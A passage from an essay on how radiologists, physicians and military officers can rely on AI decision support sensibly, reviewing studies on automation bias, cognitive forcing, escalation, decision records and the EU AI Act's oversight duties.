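The cadets' resistance to wrong advice would not necessarily have helped either. They knew that their adviser was identifying the aircraft in front of them, and in the easier rounds they could check its answer against the guide. A planner who thinks that Maven has already compared the file with recent pictures sees no contradictory advice to resist. Even if he is sceptical of everything on the screen, he may not ask for a new picture, because he believes that someone or something has already looked at one.

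A radiologist could make the same mistake. Suppose she believes that her software compares each scan with the patient's earlier ones, but it looks only at the latest. It draws a box round an old scar, which is reasonable given that scan alone. She takes the box to mean that the spot is new or growing, so she recommends a biopsy without opening the scan from five years ago. Even if the software's accuracy figures were excellent and she knew them well, she could not learn from them that she still had to compare the scans herself.

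## Working practices that make reliance reasonable

The radiologist who thought her software had compared two scans might have avoided that mistake if, before she read them, the screen had shown a one-line notice that the software examines only the latest scan. Such misunderstandings are easiest to correct at the start of a decision, when the user confirms that the case fits what the system does.

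### Confirming that the case falls within the intended use

A hospital can automate part of this check by blocking the software from reading scans of children, or scans from a machine it hasn't been tested on. The radiologist has to notice the rest, such as old tuberculosis scars. The officer mainly has to check how old the picture is and what kind of district it shows. This takes seconds if the limits of the test are on his screen, but he will probably skip it if he has to look for them in a manual.

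The evidence for this check is indirect. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. In the records of 6,928 patients, the software's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. That advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, but not among the most severely ill. A doctor who knew this would have reason to be careful with the recommendations for the first group, but not to distrust them merely because a patient was very ill.

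A general warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that in three experiments in a medical setting, warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases.

### Forming a judgment before seeing the output

The radiologist next reads the scan without the software's box and writes down what she thinks. Hiding the output until then is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people think at the moment of decision. Doctors already used other forms, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

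*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 American internet users. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

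| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals on which the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing participants to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it more than tripled their accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, apparently because participants also followed correct suggestions less often, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Deciding first was not measurably better than waiting or clicking. Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance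 most, so a hospital that uses these designs should expect complaints.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The techniques did especially poorly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

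The most direct medical comparison is a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The rest first answered with ordinary resources, such as medical websites, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

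The group that saw the AI before answering averaged 85 per cent. The group that answered first averaged 75 per cent alone and 82 per cent after seeing the AI. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance, since the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group scored 8.9 points higher, which is less likely to be chance.

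This may not count against forming a judgment first, because the second group's AI was not giving an independent opinion. Physicians pasted their answers into it with the case, though it was supposed to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases from that group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had not seen such answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of influence. A hospital can prevent it by storing the doctor's first opinion where the software cannot read it.

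The trial can't show which order catches more mistakes, because the researchers did not plant wrong outputs. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with it second (723 after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure). An extra minute or so is tolerable in a ten-minute case but not for a radiologist who has two minutes per scan. Michael Bernstein, whose mock jurors judged a radiologist much less harshly for having first read the scan without the AI, told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to decide for itself how to weigh legal protection against efficiency.

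A hospital short of time might ask for a first opinion only on scans the software has marked. The request would then reveal that the software had marked the scan, so the hospital would also have to ask for opinions on some unmarked scans.

The officer looks at the building only because the software nominated it, so he can't judge it before the software does. But an analyst can judge it without knowing the score. Headquarters could give her pictures of ten nominated buildings mixed with ten ordinary ones and ask her what each building is. This doubles the number of buildings she examines, but it also shows how often she mistakes an ordinary building for a weapons store.

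### Showing uncertainty or several options

Some designers hope that less definite advice will prevent overreliance, but merely displaying the AI's confidence is weak protection. In one version of the carbohydrate experiment, the screen also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and these participants did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A confidence figure can still help people who know how to use it, provided that it is well calibrated.

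Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians complex sepsis cases, with either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. A panel of five experts had decided beforehand which treatments were best.

| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
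| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation produced clearly better decisions than the list of options to avoid, although no kind of advice was clearly better than none. Physicians often improved a poor recommendation by choosing a slightly different dose. A few wrote that the advice made them reconsider the patient, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me". However, physicians chose exactly the treatment the AI had proposed in 26.8 per cent of decisions when they could see its proposal, compared with 8.0 per cent when they could not. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

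### Checking against a source the system did not use

When the radiologist looks at the same scan again, she may repeat the software's mistake, so a second look is more useful if she brings new information to it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists found 71 per cent of cancers normally but only 39 per cent when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. They also spent less time looking at those mammograms.

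*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated their own information and the AI's as independent, which is a mistake when both come from the same scan. If a blurred edge makes a scar look like a tumour to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is only weak evidence of a tumour.

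The software may save enough time for radiologists to check scans against older ones. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that AI tools saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per chest X-ray. If the saving is 10 seconds per scan, 100 scans would save 1,000 seconds. If 15 of those scans have a box and comparing each with an older scan takes a minute, the checks would take 900 seconds. But if the hospital uses all the saved time to give the radiologist more scans, none is left for the checks. Prompts can also slow reading. In the eye-tracking study, mammograms with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

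### Escalating disagreement

If the radiologist still disagrees with the software after checking an independent source, she should be able to ask a colleague. The colleague should read the scan before learning her conclusion or the software's result. Otherwise he may just side with whichever he hears first.

Liu and Wu tested a simpler form of escalation in an experiment published in July 2026, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. Ninety-six Chinese physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and could then change their own. The researchers varied what the physicians read about responsibility.

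| What physicians read | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how responsibility is divided | 59.2% |
| The physician bears full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developer share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, which is further evidence against relying on a notice. Reminders at the moment of disagreement apparently helped. Physicians who received them changed their answers more often than those who read nothing, so the reminders did not work simply by making physicians more stubborn. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start to ignore the reminders over time.

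Escalating a disagreement to a colleague takes more time than a reminder. If the radiologist and the software disagree on 100 of 1,000 scans and a colleague needs three minutes for each disputed scan, the reviews take five hours. The hospital can reduce this time by sending the colleague only the disagreements that remain after a check against an older scan.

Some disputes will remain open. The radiologist can often recommend another scan in three months, though waiting may delay treatment if the spot is cancer. The officer has a firmer default, because the law treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt and presumes that a home is not in military use. He also needs to be able to refer the dispute to someone who does not have a daily quota of targets to meet.

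### When human review makes a strong system less accurate

All these practices assume that a human check improves the result, but sometimes it does not. In the carbohydrate experiment, anyone who always accepted the AI's ingredient would have been right 75 per cent of the time, while participants who could overrule it were right 56 or 57 per cent of the time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87 per cent, slightly above both groups of physicians who used it, though the differences were not statistically clear.

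Newer systems may widen the gap. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports that ChatGPT o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. It also describes a comparison in which a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors normally have these resources, but the resources would have to improve their accuracy a great deal for them to match the system. In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon outperform both physicians and AI under physicians' control at five cognitive tasks. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, they also note that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human.

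In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, physicians given one recommended treatment chose well far more often than they would have by always following it. Their review helped because the system was weak on the cases they were given, even though it had looked better than doctors across all patients.

Care therefore can't require the user to overrule the software whenever her impression differs. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist read 900 correctly and would have reached 920 by always deferring to the software, which was right in 60 of their 100 disagreements. Suppose older scans are available for 30 of the disputed cases and help her get 28 of them right. If she defers in the other 70, where the software is right 42 times, her total rises to 930. If she instead sends those 70 to a colleague who gets 50 right, the total is 938.

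The doctor in this example improves on the software because she uses information it did not have. The hospital has to find out whether its own doctors also improve on the software. If it follows up 200 rejected recommendations and finds that the doctor was right in only 70, those rejections corrected 70 errors and introduced 130. The hospital should then ask doctors to name new evidence, or consult a colleague, before they reject a recommendation. Doctors should still check that the software analysed the right patient's scan, because they can do this without being better than the software at finding tumours.

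This argument for deferring is much weaker for targeting, because an army rarely knows how accurate its software is in actual use, and the score leaves out who is in the building.

### What the individual and the institution control

An individual can carry out these practices only if the institution makes them possible.

| | Radiologist or officer | Hospital or military command |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Notices that this case does not fit | Displays the limits and blocks obvious misuse |
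| Time | Reports that there is too little for a proper check | Sets staffing and the number of cases or targets |
| Training | Learns the system's known failures | Provides practice with realistic errors and measures the results |
| Independent evidence | Asks for it and examines it | Makes old scans, new pictures and colleagues available |
| Disagreement | Objects and gives reasons | Protects people who object and decides promptly |
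| Monitoring | Reports suspected errors | Compares recommendations with outcomes |
| Withdrawal | Stops relying on an output that looks wrong | Suspends the system for everyone |

The right-hand column probably matters more for overall safety. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, cites researchers who concluded, after introducing such systems, that most failures came from organisation and from how people and software worked together, rather than from the algorithms.

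A hospital should decide in advance what will make it suspend the software. Suppose a version wrongly marks 5 per cent of healthy scans. In a month with 1,000 healthy scans, the hospital can expect about 50 false marks, and chance alone will rarely produce more than 64. If an update raises the number to 120, the hospital has good reason to stop using that version while it investigates. It may take years to confirm who was healthy, so the hospital can treat a sudden rise in the total number of marks as an early warning.

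If an institution neglects its part, the person at the screen may still take the blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

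One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed operator error, but a presidential commission also found serious faults in the training and the design of the control room. The operators had made mistakes, but the light did not show whether the valve was actually closed. Staff who thought Maven had checked the age of its data would have been in a similar position.

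Elish's argument does not excuse every user. A radiologist who could have opened an old scan with one click had real control over that part of the decision, and a court can hold her responsible for it. Blaming her for a high false-alarm rate the hospital never told her about is much harder to justify. In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point about targeting to a congressional human rights commission. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. She doubted that a person supervising several systems would have the time and information to stop a wrong recommendation.

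The European Union's AI Act turns this division of duties into law for high-risk systems. Article 14 is mainly about design, and requires the provider, usually the developer, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate to the system, the provider must enable them to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

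Article 26 applies to the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and, in most cases, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

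The two articles put most of the burden on organisations, which fits Elish's concern. A doctor who runs her own practice may be the deployer and would then have both sets of duties in the table. Neither article sets a minimum time per scan, but a hospital that allowed too little time for a check could hardly claim to have given its radiologist the necessary support. The duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. They will never apply to an exclusively military system, though a command could adopt them as its own rules.

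### What a decision record should contain

A useful record contains the software's version, the inputs and their dates, the output, the time the user spent, the independent check, and the reason for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. It should also include any opinion the user formed before seeing the output. Software can fill in the first four entries automatically, so the user has to write only a sentence or two, which might take 30 seconds.

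A record of the model version, the inputs, the user's first opinion and the time spent on each case lets an investigator separate causes of error that look the same afterwards. The investigator can rerun the case with the same version and inputs to see whether old data or the model produced the error. The first opinion shows whether the user changed her mind after seeing the score. If the user spent four seconds on a case that needs two minutes, her claim that she compared two scans is hard to believe. If every record from one afternoon shows four seconds, the investigator should ask who set the workload.

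Collected records also help institutions learn. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called for reviews after military operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties disclose when AI was involved. Both would be difficult without records of which strikes began with a machine recommendation.

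Records easily become misleading. A tired radiologist can paste "reviewed and agree" into 60 reports without reviewing anything. A form that requires a written reason only when she rejects the software's recommendation can make this worse, because accepting is quicker. The hospital should therefore ask for a reason in both cases. It can also check a small sample each month to see whether the reasons refer to facts about the patient and whether she opened the old scans she mentions.

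### Two decisions from recommendation to record

Suppose the radiologist from the opening example can use these practices. She first reads the chest scan alone and writes that the small spot in the left lung is probably an old scar. The software then displays its box and the score of 0.83. The patient is an adult, so the case is within the software's intended use, but his history includes tuberculosis. According to the hospital's one-page summary, only 40 per cent of spots with this score in patients with tuberculosis scars are tumours.

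A 40 per cent chance of a tumour is still far too high to ignore. The doctor opens a scan from five years ago and finds the same solid spot at the same size. If a spot that stays unchanged for that long is 20 times as common among scars as among tumours, the odds of a tumour fall from 2:3 to 2:60, a chance of about 3 per cent. Hospital rules require a second reader when somebody rejects a score above 0.8, so a colleague compares the two scans without seeing the score. He also thinks the spot is a scar. The doctor recommends no biopsy, and the patient avoids the needle that collapsed his lung in the first version of the story.

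The officer receives the nomination at 14:00, and the commander wants an answer by 14:20. The picture is two days old, but the developers tested the software only on pictures less than six hours old. An analyst who has not seen the score describes the building as a storehouse of unknown use. A new drone flight will take 40 minutes. The officer asks why the deadline is 14:20 and learns that it comes from the day's target schedule. Nothing suggests that anyone is about to move or use the weapons, so the commander agrees to wait for the flight.

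At 14:50 the drone shows laundry and several children in the yard. The building may still contain weapons, because the new picture does not explain the lorries or the phone that had been at a known weapons store. But the commander must now also consider two families, and the officer recommends against a strike. The commander suspends the strike and orders further observation.

| Entry | Radiologist's record | Officer's record |
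|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Inputs and dates | Today's chest scan | Phone data four days old; picture two days old |
| Output | Possible tumour, 0.83 | Weapons store, 0.83 |
| First judgment | Probably an old scar | Analyst without the score: storehouse, use unknown |
| Time spent | Five minutes, plus three by a colleague | 55 minutes, including 40 waiting for the drone |
| Independent check | Scan from five years ago; spot unchanged | New drone picture; children and laundry in the yard |
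| Decision and reason | Rejected: unchanged for five years, second reader agrees | No strike now: families present, no urgent threat, military use unconfirmed |

If a rocket crew had been preparing to fire on a town from the building, the officer could not have waited 40 minutes. He would have had to record why the flight was not feasible and which quicker checks he had made, such as asking whether another aircraft already had a view of the yard. He would also have had to tell the commander that the picture was too old to show whether anyone was living there, so that the commander could consider that possibility.

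After the commander suspends the strike, the officer must also send the new picture to the people who maintain the target database, and they must correct the entry. If the picture stays in his file, as the analyst's note about the school in Minab reportedly stayed in a separate system, the software may nominate the same building the next day to an officer who doesn't know about the families.
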